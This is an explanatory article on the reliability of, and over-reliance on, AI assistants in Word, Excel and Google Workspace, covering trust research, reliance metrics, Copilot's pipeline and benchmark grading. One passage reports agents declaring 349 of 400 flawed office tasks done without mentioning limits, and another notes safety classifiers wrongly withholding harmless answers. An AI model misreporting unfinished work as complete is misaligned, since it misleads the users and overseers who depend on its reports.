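# Reliability of and over-reliance on AI assistants in office software

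## What are AI assistants in office software, and what counts as relying on them too much?

AI assistants in office software are features of word processors, spreadsheets, email and meeting programs that draft, summarise, calculate or edit for the user. Most run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. An embedded assistant works inside the office program itself and can read the user's files, mail or meetings, and often change them. A suggestion is anything the assistant offers for the user to accept, from the last three words of a sentence to a rebuilt budget.

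Some suggestions are wrong, and a wrong one usually looks as tidy as a right one. A formula can leave out the last row of a table and still return a believable total. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The citations did harm only because the lawyers passed them on.

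### The forms an assistant takes

The simplest form is the inline suggestion. When someone types "Thank you for" in an email, the software suggests "getting back to me so quickly" in grey text, and pressing Tab accepts it. The user reads the whole suggestion in about a second and knows better than anyone whether it fits.

A side-pane chat lets users ask questions in ordinary language next to the document. A sales manager might ask why the March total is lower than February's, or ask for a column that shows the difference. In Excel, the assistant, Copilot, can now edit the workbook as well as answer questions. Microsoft's release notes for 4 November 2026 describe chat replies with links to every sheet, table or range that Copilot has just changed. Before that, users had to find the changes themselves.

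A summary button condenses a long text in one click. For example, an employee back from a week's leave can get a one-paragraph summary of a thread of forty emails. This saves time because the user doesn't read the original, but it also leaves the user with little to check the summary against.

An agent carries out a task in many steps and changes the file itself. If a user asks it to turn a quarterly report into ten slides in the company's template, it picks the figures, builds the charts and lays out the slides. Microsoft's April post *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced that this way of working was now the default for Microsoft 365 Copilot subscribers. It described the earlier Copilot as a "passive partner" that could answer questions about a document but was poor at acting on it.

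Agents also change when a user has to decide. With an inline suggestion, the user sees the words before accepting them. With an agent, the user hands over the task before any output exists and reviews the result afterwards, if at all. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied these as separate decisions, called delegation and adoption, in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team without anyone seeing its answer first, unless the humans had muted it. On others, the humans gave their own answer, then saw the agents' suggestions and chose. Muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving the agents on would have, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight. Trivia is very different from office work, but the distinction still applies,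 because a person who reviews an agent's work carefully can still be careless about which tasks to give it.

### The main products in late 2026

Microsoft and Google sell the best-known assistants of this kind. Microsoft calls its range Copilot. *Building the system for AI at work* (Spataro, 2026), a letter to customers from Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, lists a general chat, Copilot inside the Microsoft 365 programs, the ready-made agents Researcher and Analyst, and Copilot Cowork, which takes on longer jobs. Copilot runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so the name does not identify a single model, and a test result for Copilot means little without its date.

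Chat assistants and office programs have become hard to tell apart. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) rolled out Office in Copilot, which puts full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing inside the Copilot app. According to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), the separate agents for creating such files will be retired by the end of December because the chat now creates them directly. For customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, Cowork also uses signals in email, meetings and chats to recommend the next task to hand over to it. According to Constantin's *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026), a report from Microsoft's Ignite conference, Frontier customers are also getting Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background.

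Google's assistant, Gemini, is built into Gmail, Docs, Sheets and the rest of Google Workspace. Its side panels used to differ from program to program. In September 2026 Google gave them all the same features, including the ability to complete tasks that span several programs, according to *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace* (Li, 2026). In November Google (2026) announced that it was expanding Gemini in Gmail to more Workspace users.

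### Where the idea of over-reliance comes from

Researchers worried about over-reliance on automation long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways in which people and automation go wrong together. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they traced largely to false alarms. Designers who ignore how rare a fault is will build a warning that goes off mostly when nothing is wrong, and operators learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also put part of the blame on designers and managers, who commit what they called abuse when they automate a job without thinking about what it leaves for the human to do.

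Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, added trust to the discussion of misuse and disuse. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

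Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as behaviour, and connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. The reverse also happens in offices, where someone who doubts the assistant's summary may forward it anyway because a meeting starts in two minutes.

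The modern vocabulary follows from this split between attitude and behaviour. For office assistants the terms work as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistently an assistant gives correct output across tasks, repeated attempts and users | The same request yields a correct formula on Monday and again on Tuesday |
| Trust | A user's attitude towards the assistant | "I think it's good with numbers" |
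| Over-reliance | Accepting output that is wrong | Sending a summary that names the wrong deadline |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or needlessly redoing output that is right | Adding up by hand a column that the assistant had already added correctly |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right output and rejecting or correcting wrong output | Keeping the draft but fixing the date in it |
| Calibration | The match between how confident a person or model is and how often the output is right | Of the answers marked 90% certain, nine in ten are correct |

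Lee and See use "calibration" in a related but slightly different sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. A model's stated confidence could help users judge its answers, but only if it tracks correctness, and in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments it often didn't. One agent was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. When humans and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence to pick the correct answer worked about as well as chance.

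Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is high when a person's trust differs from one function of a system to the next. For example, a user with high specificity might let the assistant polish a paragraph but check every formula. General-purpose assistants encourage users to accept a formula unchecked because they liked the polished paragraph, since both jobs happen in the same chat pane and look the same there.

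Over-reliance also differs from overdependence. Ibrahim and colleagues use over-reliance for a failure in a single instance, usually unintended, and overdependence for the longer habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment and practice. A person could hand every draft to an assistant for years, check each one carefully, and never over-rely on it, but their own writing might still get worse.

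### Two rates and a count

Because over-reliance is behaviour, researchers can count it. The two basic measures are fractions with different denominators:

- over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
- under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Fourteen errors reach the final work, and the user redoes four pieces of work unnecessarily.

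If the same user gets a better assistant, which makes 98 right suggestions and 2 wrong ones, and accepts both wrong ones, the over-reliance rate rises to 100%. But the finished work is much better, because it contains only 2 errors.

The arithmetic that connects these figures is short:

surviving errors = number of suggestions × share that are wrong × over-reliance rate

This gives 14 errors for the first assistant (100 × 0.20 × 0.70) and 2 for the second (100 × 0.02 × 1.00). To get down to 2 errors with the first assistant, the user would have to catch 18 of the 20 wrong suggestions, which would mean an over-reliance rate of 10%. Few people check that well for long, so improving the assistant may improve the finished work more than urging users to be careful.

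Reporting only the errors that get through, without the rate, would still be a mistake. The count of 2 doesn't show that the user caught none of the errors. If the next wrong suggestion is in a payroll total, nothing in this user's behaviour suggests that they will catch it. The count also grows with use. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the user accepts everything, 1,000 suggestions leave 20 errors, more than the careless-looking first case left in 100. People hand more work to assistants that seem to work well, so the number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls.

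The rate also has a weakness when errors are rare. With 2 wrong suggestions it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and with none it is undefined. This is one reason experimenters often plant enough errors to measure. Neither figure reflects how serious an error is, so a clumsy adjective counts as much as a misplaced decimal point.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Software companies can easily log how often users accept suggestions. Finding out whether the suggestions were right takes far more work, so it is tempting to treat acceptance as a stand-in for reliance. In the first example the user accepted 90 of 100 suggestions. The same 90% is compatible with almost anything:

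| Suggestions right / wrong | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 76 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| 80 / 20 | 70 | 20 | 90% | 100% | 12.5% | 20 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The user in the last row judges every suggestion correctly, while the user in the third row accepts every error and rejects some good work. A log of accepted suggestions would not show this difference. A high acceptance rate may mean that the assistant is good, that the user is not checking its work, or both.

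Usage figures have the same gap. When Microsoft made file-editing the default in April 2026, it reported that weekly tries per user had risen by 52% in Word and 67% in Excel, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings by 21% and 65%. These numbers are good evidence that people liked the new version and used it more, but they don't measure how many of the edits were correct or how many incorrect ones users kept.

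Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI. Eight of the studies measured how often users agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that neither measure shows whether the user was right to do so. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, but they call this merely complying, because the person has not distinguished good advice from bad.

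The two basic rates don't account for what the user would have done alone. Suppose that in 8 of the 14 cases where the user accepted a wrong suggestion in the first example, they would have made the same mistake unaided. The assistant then misled them only 6 times. To separate mistakes the AI caused from those people would have made anyway, many experiments have people give their own answer first, then see the AI's, then make a final decision. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures built on this design. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where they started right and the AI was wrong. If the user in the example started with the right answer in the other 12 of the 20 cases and gave it up in 6 of them, relative self-reliance is 50%. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out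 of those where they started wrong and the AI was right.

These measures are fairer to the user, but they suit a laboratory better than an office, because hardly anyone writes a formula by hand before asking the assistant for one. Studies also use different denominators, so "over-reliance" may mean different things in different papers. Gor and colleagues reported a rate of 1.7% in their tournaments, where it meant giving up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one, so that figure isn't comparable to the 70% in the example.

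Over-reliance is also hard to measure in office work because much of the output is not clearly right or wrong. A summary of ten statements may contain one false one. If the whole summary counts as one suggestion, it is wrong, and a user who sends it on has an over-reliance rate of 100%. If each statement counts separately, the same user accepted nine right suggestions and one wrong one. A draft reply may be accurate but too curt for the client, and colleagues may disagree about that. Most research on reliance used tasks with a fixed correct answer, where people could accept or reject a suggestion, and Raees and Papangelis say that generated text may need different measures. Until those exist, readers can interpret a reported rate only if they know what the researchers counted as one suggestion.

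### Why stated trust is not enough

Another shortcut is to ask people in surveys whether they trust the assistant. Trust is an attitude, and Lee and See wrote that it guides reliance without fully determining it. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability also affect how much they rely on the assistant. As Raees and Papangelis point out, a user may also rate an assistant highly because it tends to agree with them, and the two can agree on a wrong answer.

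High trust isn't a fault in itself. If an assistant gets 98 formulas in 100 right, a user who trusts it a great deal has judged it well, whether or not they notice the other two. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which researchers used a questionnaire to measure how inclined people were to trust automation in general, then had them monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting group caught 53.4% of the failures and the less trusting group caught 18.7%, the opposite of what most people would expect.

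## How does an assistant produce a suggestion and an explanation, and where do errors enter?

A wrong suggestion can come from an outdated file, a misread column in the right file, or the language model itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft publishes the steps it follows to handle a request. In outline, Copilot adds material to the user's prompt, sends it to a language model, processes the response and returns it to the program.

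Suppose a manager types into Word: "Write a paragraph on what we agreed about next year's travel budget."

### From the prompt to the file

In this prompt, "we" might mean the team or the whole department, and "next year" might mean the calendar or financial year. When a prompt is ambiguous, Copilot may use the language model to fill in more detail, which Microsoft calls prompt enrichment. According to Microsoft, enrichment relies on the model and not on any knowledge of the user, so it would not reveal that the company's financial year starts in April. Copilot may then search for the wrong year's budget.

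The assistant then searches for relevant material and gives the model the files, emails or web pages it finds, so that the model can base its answer on them. This is called grounding. For work content, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, which connects an organisation's files, emails, chats and calendars. Microsoft indexes this content by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for "travel budget" could find a file called "Trip costs".

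When Copilot searches the web, it writes its own queries, which can be very short. In an example Microsoft published around 2024, a user asks for a 200-word report on the finances and business strategy of a company called Fabrikam. Copilot sends the Bing search engine two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". A relevant page that neither query finds can't contribute to the answer.

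The search can also find the wrong version of a file. If Copilot retrieves the September draft of the travel budget when the company approved a different one in November, the paragraph can match its source and still be wrong. Microsoft warns that answers may be outdated when users point Copilot at an earlier version of a file, and more general when Copilot finds no relevant source that it can open. A general answer would be easy to notice in a paragraph about what one team agreed, but harder to notice in one about the notice period in a supplier's contract, where the usual period sounds as plausible as the real one.

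Copilot retrieves only work content that the user has permission to see. If the approved budget is in a finance folder that the manager can't open, Copilot will base the paragraph on whatever else it finds. Access can also be too wide. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that many employees can see far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and old group memberships. The article is about leaks, but wide access probably affects accuracy too, because Copilot can then draw on other teams' drafts and copies. The controls can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite rules meant to block it.

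Users can sometimes catch a bad source at this stage. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel data sources*, the Excel assistant asks users to confirm which work files it may use, and an approval lasts for the rest of the chat. A user who reads the file names might notice the word "draft" in one of them.

Copilot then combines the request, the retrieved material and Microsoft's standing instructions into the context, the text from which the model works. Emails fit into it easily, but spreadsheets are harder. *Auto-Formula* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), a study of formula prediction, points out that a sheet has no clear machine-readable boundaries. It may hold several tables, headings on more than one level and stray notes, and what a database would store as a column may run across the page. People use borders, colours and spacing to work out what belongs together. If the travel budget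 has columns for "Requested" and "Approved" under a shared heading of "2027", an assistant that picks up only the shared heading may report the requested amount as the budget.

The model now generates the paragraph. Grounding gives it the right facts but doesn't restrict it to them. Microsoft acknowledges that when Copilot summarises several sources, it may include information that none of them contains. In this kind of error, called fabrication, the model might add that the finance director signed off the budget, because paragraphs about budgets often mention a sign-off.

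Mistakes at this step can be hard to see even in a short text. In Microsoft's Fabrikam example, the sample answer gives the company's total funding as $83.4 million and then, in its last sentence, as "over $55 million". Both figures can be true, but a reader who wants to quote one of them has to check the sources.

After the model responds, Copilot runs more searches of Microsoft Graph and checks the response. Microsoft lists security, compliance and privacy checks, as well as classifiers that flag potentially harmful text, but it doesn't list redoing calculations. The classifiers can also introduce errors, because Copilot may withhold the answer or change the subject when one wrongly flags harmless text.

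This stage also includes what Microsoft calls command generation, which produces the instructions the program needs to change a file as the user asked, such as which cell to fill. Even a correct total does damage if the command puts it in the wrong cell and overwrites a figure that other formulas use.

Finally, the result goes back to the program for the user to review. In Word, the manager might read the paragraph before keeping it. In Excel, Copilot edits the workbook directly by default, so the changes are already there when the user reviews them. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, users must switch from edit mode to plan mode to see a plan first, or to chat mode to keep the answers in the chat pane. If several people have the workbook open, they can all see Copilot's changes once someone saves them, even if nobody has checked them.

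### What each kind of output leaves to inspect

An assistant can answer the same question with a sentence in a chat pane, a formula, a call to a language model inside a cell, or a series of edits by an agent. These forms leave very different amounts of evidence.

| Output | What ends up in the file | What the user can inspect | What the user can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Nothing, unless the user copies it in | The text and any sources it cites | How the model got from the sources to the text |
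| Generated formula | A working formula | Every function and cell reference, and what happens when the data change | Why the model chose this formula |
| Model call in a cell | The prompt and the latest result | The prompt and the cells it refers to | Any working behind the result |
| Agent's edits | Changes to cells, sheets or charts | The finished file, the change history and the reasoning shown in the pane | Edits that the change history doesn't cover |

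When an assistant suggests a formula, the language model chooses the formula and Excel does the arithmetic. Excel won't add up a column wrongly, so the errors are in the choice of functions and cells. The model makes that choice without running Excel's calculations itself. Mukul Singh, who worked on the Excel agent, said in an interview published by Microsoft that Excel has its own engine, but "the model doesn't know it."

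Chen and colleagues split a formula into a template, which holds the functions, and the cell references that fill it. In their example, a user wants to know how often "Brown", the word in cell C41, occurs in cells C7 to C37, and the right formula is =COUNTIF(C7:C37,C41). Chen and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the template and every reference match what the user wrote. This is stricter than most users need, since =SUM(A1:A3) and =A1+A2+A3 give the same total, but it shows how many parts of a formula can be wrong. In the real spreadsheets they examined, over 43% of formulas used more than one function and over 59% had more than one parameter. A user who can read formulas can check each part, since all of them are visible in the cell.

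An agent works through a task in many steps. Copilot in Excel makes a plan, carries it out and checks whether the results match what the user wanted. This check can catch a broken formula but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the request, because the same misunderstanding may shape the check. If the agent mistakes a subtotal row for ordinary data in its first step, every later chart and summary will count those amounts twice.

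Small error rates also add up over a long chain of steps. If an agent took ten steps, each right 98% of the time and independent of the others, all ten would be right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can fix some of its own mistakes, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

Excel keeps a record of supported edits that users can check for up to 365 days, but edits made with some features or older versions may be missing, according to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*. Since May 2026, the Show Changes pane in Excel for the web has also marked edits that a collaborator made with Copilot, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026). Users can ask Copilot what it changed, but its reply is a generated summary of the record, which Show Changes displays directly.

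### Excel's COPILOT() function

For about a year, Excel testers could call a language model from within a formula. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (August 2025)* (2025) announced the COPILOT() function for Beta Channel users with a Copilot licence. Google Sheets had gained a similar function, AI(), a couple of months earlier, according to Neowin's *Here are all the new features Microsoft added to Excel* (2025).

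The function took pieces of instruction and references to cells, and Excel joined them into one prompt. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, a support page from the preview period, gives this example:

=COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories", A1:A4)

Excel replaced the two ranges with their values and sent the resulting sentence to a model in Microsoft's cloud. The model received nothing else from the workbook. Its reply appeared in the cell or spread over several.

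Microsoft recommended the function for summarising feedback, sorting comments by sentiment and making up sample data. It told users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using the function for workbook lookups, financial reporting or legal documents. In an early version of the page, Microsoft also said the function might give a different result each time it recalculated.

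Bastick (2025) pointed out in *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, an article for the accountants' professional body ICAEW, that these warnings ruled out most of what people use spreadsheets for. Bastick gave the function the initial sales and growth rates of five products and asked for five years of figures. Every figure for the final year was wrong. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, a difference of less than a tenth of one percent. The cell held only the prompt, with no calculation to trace, so the only way to find the error was to work out the figures separately.

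In another test, Bastick left the column headings out of the range. The function labelled its totals "Sum of Values", although the heading "Sales" was directly above the data. When asked for the states of Australia, it included two territories. The function then used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so the wrong answers are weak evidence about current models. The calculation was missing because of how the function was designed, and a better model would not have supplied it.

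In Microsoft's launch announcement, *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function*, Pidgeon presented the function's link to Excel's calculation engine as an advantage because results would update whenever the data changed. But results could also change when the data had not, because the model might answer the same prompt differently or Microsoft might replace the model. One commenter under Microsoft's August post compared this to wrapping every formula in RAND(), Excel's random number function. Microsoft's remedy was to paste the results back as plain values, which kept them stable but removed the prompt, so later readers could not see where the text had come from.

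Large tables posed a similar problem. Users could make only 100 calls every ten minutes. Pidgeon suggested saving calls by sending a whole range at once, but acknowledged in the same announcement that the function could leave out rows when it returned a large range. A user with 300 customer comments therefore had to either send them one at a time and hit the limit, or send them together and count the rows that came back.

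Microsoft kept developing the function into 2026. Its product roadmap entry *Excel* (2025) listed general release for December 2026, and Microsoft added web search to the function in May 2026. On 13 August, however, Microsoft announced in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) that it would retire the function on 14 September. The current version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* confirms that it has been unavailable since then.

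Microsoft said it withdrew the function to streamline Copilot in Excel and offer its help through a supported interface, the side pane. It did not mention accuracy, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the company found the function too unreliable. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) called the explanation a "lame excuse" and argued that the pane was no replacement, because a formula stays in the workbook, recalculates and is visible to anyone who opens the file, while someone has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. The last point applies only to chat mode, since in edit mode the pane can write a column of results itself. The request that produced them still stays in the chat and not in the cells.

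Old workbooks still contain results from the function. According to Microsoft, Excel keeps a cell's last calculated value until the cell recalculates, and then shows the #NAME? error. Until then, a reader may see a normal-looking answer that nobody can generate again.

### Why an explanation may not match the computation

Assistants often add a sentence or two explaining what a formula does, which the model generates in the same way as any other text. Excel runs only the formula, so a mismatch between the formula and its explanation produces no error message. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that Copilot's explanations of its formulas are fluent and grammatically correct but can be inaccurate.

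When a model writes a formula and an explanation together, the user's request is part of the context for both. The model is likely to repeat the request in its explanation, whether or not the formula does what the user asked. The explanation may therefore describe the formula the user wanted rather than the one in the cell.

Excel also has an "Explain this formula" command, which explains a formula already in the sheet. According to Microsoft's *Understand formulas with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot generates this explanation too. The explanation may stay closer to the formula because there is no new user request for Copilot to repeat, but it isn't a record of how Excel calculated the result. Neither is the reasoning that Copilot shows in the pane while it edits a workbook.

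Fluent descriptions can be wrong even about the product itself. When Bastick asked Copilot how the new COPILOT() function worked, it gave the wrong syntax, including an argument for options that did not exist. It also stated that the function had no usage limits.

### A worked example

A small table of sales shows how a wrong formula and a reassuring explanation can appear together. The headings are in row 1.

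| Row | A: Year | B: Region | C: Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2024 | North | 100 |
| 3 | 2025 | North | 150 |
| 4 | 2025 | South | 90 |
| 5 | 2025 | North | 50 |

A user asks for North's sales in 2025. The assistant writes:

=SUMIF(B2:B5,"North",C2:C5)

It explains that the formula adds up North's sales for 2025. The cell shows 300.

SUMIF looks through one range for cells that meet a condition and adds the matching cells from another range. Here it looks for "North" in column B, finds it in rows 2, 3 and 5, and adds 100 + 150 + 50. The formula never refers to column A, so it includes the sales from 2024. The right answer is 150 + 50 = 200, which needs SUMIFS, a function that accepts several conditions:

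=SUMIFS(C2:C5,A2:A5,2025,B2:B5,"North")

Excel calculated the first formula correctly. The "2025" in the explanation came from the user's question, and nothing in the formula limits the total to that year. A user who reads only the explanation and the total has no reason to object, but could notice the missing year by reading the formula. A rough check against the table would also catch the error, since North can't have sold 300 in 2025 when North and South together sold only 290.

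In a table with thousands of rows, it is easier to edit a year and see whether the total changes. The user should do this in a copy of the file or undo the edit afterwards.

| Change to the data | Right answer | Result of the SUMIF formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 |
| A3 from 2025 to 2024 | 50 | 300 |
| A2 from 2024 to 2025 | 300 | 300 |
| A4 from 2025 to 2024 | 200 | 300 |

Changing A3 exposes the mistake. It moves 150 of North's sales out of 2025, so the total should fall from 200 to 50, but the formula still gives 300. Changing A2 should raise the total from 200 to 300. The formula gives 300 both before and after, so the user can spot the mistake only by checking whether the result changed. A user who looked only at the new total would find it correct and might conclude that the formula worked. Changing A4 is no use as a test, because that row belongs to South and shouldn't affect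 the total.

The third line of the table also shows how such a mistake can stay hidden. If every row in the sheet had been from 2025, the faulty formula would have given the right total until someone added sales from another year.

This test works only if the cell contains a formula. A 300 copied from a chat answer would stay the same whatever happened to the data, so the test would show only that the cell was static. With a model call such as COPILOT(), the number might change, but the user couldn't be sure whether the new year or a new run of the model had changed it.

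A formula can pass the test and still contain an error. The SUMIFS formula reacts correctly to all three changes, but its ranges stop at row 5. If someone types a new sale of 70 for North in 2025 into row 6, the right total becomes 270 and the formula still gives 200.

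## How do developers test these assistants before and after release?

Before release, developers run an assistant on a fixed set of tasks and score the results. After release, they track how people use and rate it. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) calls tests on fixed datasets offline evaluation and tests with live users or simulations online evaluation. Offline tests are cheaper, but they can't cover everything people will ask for.

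| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference file | Whether the result matches a known right answer | Good answers that differ from the reference |
| Expert rubric | Whether the output meets a list of requirements | Faults that nobody put on the list |
| Model judge | What a human grader would measure, at lower cost | Errors that also fool the judge |
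| Support check | Whether the source backs each claim in a text | Omissions, and mistakes in the source |
| Adversarial testing | Whether someone can provoke harmful output | How often ordinary requests go wrong |
| Controlled comparison of versions | Whether a change improved a chosen measure | Whatever that measure leaves out |
| Usage signals | Whether users accept and like the output | Errors that users don't notice |

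### Comparing the result with a reference file

For spreadsheets, testers often take a workbook that an expert has completed correctly, empty part of it or plant errors in it, ask the assistant to complete or repair it, and compare the result with the original. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) is a set of 321 business tasks, most of them built this way. Before a task was accepted, two finance professionals who had not written it had to solve it from the instruction alone. This review guards against ambiguous tasks, which would have several right answers but only one reference to compare them with. It eliminated about 80 of the roughly 400 original tasks.

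An ordinary program can check an assistant's work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, in which a program with no AI checks the saved files item by item. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported 349 as done without mentioning any limit, so developers can't use an agent's own report as the test.

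Spreadsheet tests produce two scores. Cell-level accuracy is the share of cells that the assistant gets right, counting only those that need to change. Task-level accuracy is the share of tasks in which the whole result is right, which in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* includes the cells that should have stayed the same. An assistant that fills in every blank correctly but overwrites one existing figure gets a perfect cell-level score but fails the task.

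The scores diverge because large tasks offer many chances to go wrong. The average task in this benchmark requires changing about 594 cells. If an assistant gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct workbook is 0.999⁵⁹⁴, or about 55%.

| Cell-level accuracy | Wrong cells per task, on average | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.9 | 0.3% |
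| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Because real errors are not independent, nobody can work out the share of tasks completed correctly from cell-level accuracy, or the reverse. In 1,000 tasks of 594 cells each, a cell-level accuracy of 99.9% means 594 wrong cells. If each wrong cell is in a different task, 406 tasks are entirely correct, but if they are all in one workbook, 999 tasks are.

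Errors seem to cluster. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, got 89.69% of the cells right in the benchmark's financial modelling tasks and completed 34% of those tasks without a mistake. The tasks averaged more than 1,100 changes each, so if errors at that rate were independent, the model would have completed almost none without a mistake. Clustering makes sense in a spreadsheet, where one wrong input affects every formula that depends on it.

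Comparing output with a reference answer can be too strict, as in Chen and colleagues' formula test, or too lenient. A test that compares only values accepts a typed-in 200 in place of a formula that returns 200. *MBABench* (2026), a test of finance spreadsheets, includes separate criteria for formulas. In one case, the grader marked a workbook down because its entries were fixed numbers that would not update if the start date changed.

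### Scoring against an expert's list

A slide deck or a chart has no single right version, so experts write a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader marks as met or not met. The rubric for one valuation chart in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* has 24 items. Half concern format, such as an axis that starts at $15.00, and half concern the data. The chart's score is the share of items it meets, so a chart with perfect formatting and entirely wrong data would score 50%.

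*GDP.xlsx* (2026), another workbook benchmark, passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion. An attempt that met 23 of 24 criteria would fail, although it would score 96% under the other rule. *GDP.xlsx* also grades only the agent's written reply and ignores any file it creates, so it tests whether the agent understood the workbook, not whether it can edit one safely. Its task writers started from work that leading models had already failed to do for them, so the benchmark is good at exposing weaknesses, but its pass rate does not estimate how often everyday requests succeed.

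Weighting also changes the score. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of slide decks, spreadsheets and reports, which has about 70 weighted criteria per task. The test's headline figure counts only the harder criteria and leaves out the baseline checks that any model should pass.

Expert grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

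### Letting a model do the grading

Expert grading takes too many hours to repeat for every new version, so developers who want to test each one often use a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. In published tests on office files, these judges mostly agree with human experts. The judge in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, opens the Excel and PowerPoint files and can run code on them. It matched human bankers on 88.2% of criteria, while the bankers matched one another on 84.6%. The judge in *MBABench* matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. In *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, three judges each matched human graders on 91% to 93% of 806 decisions about charts, and a majority vote of the three matched on 94.5%.

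Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If experts mark 80% of criteria as met, a judge that marks everything as met will agree with them 80% of the time and catch no failures at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that approves everything gets (0.80 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), which is zero. The judge in *BankerToolBench* scored 0.76, within the bankers' own range of 0.69 to 0.82. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, the better judges scored about 0.60, and the experts scored 0.59 when compared with each other. A judge can therefore agree with an expert about as often as a second expert would and still disagree fairly often.

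*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw pairs of edited workbooks, one right and one wrong, and scored each workbook separately without a rubric or special instructions. It gave the right workbook the higher score 71.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs of professional documents and workbooks chosen because surface features favoured the worse one, the figure was 68.4%. The spreadsheet result is more reliable because a cell-by-cell comparison determined which workbook was right, whereas the answer key for the professional work came from another automated grader.

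The rubric probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 72%. A judge given a criterion such as "the bar starts at 41.89" can check that detail directly instead of having to work out what might be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, likewise concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to make a judge agree with human graders.

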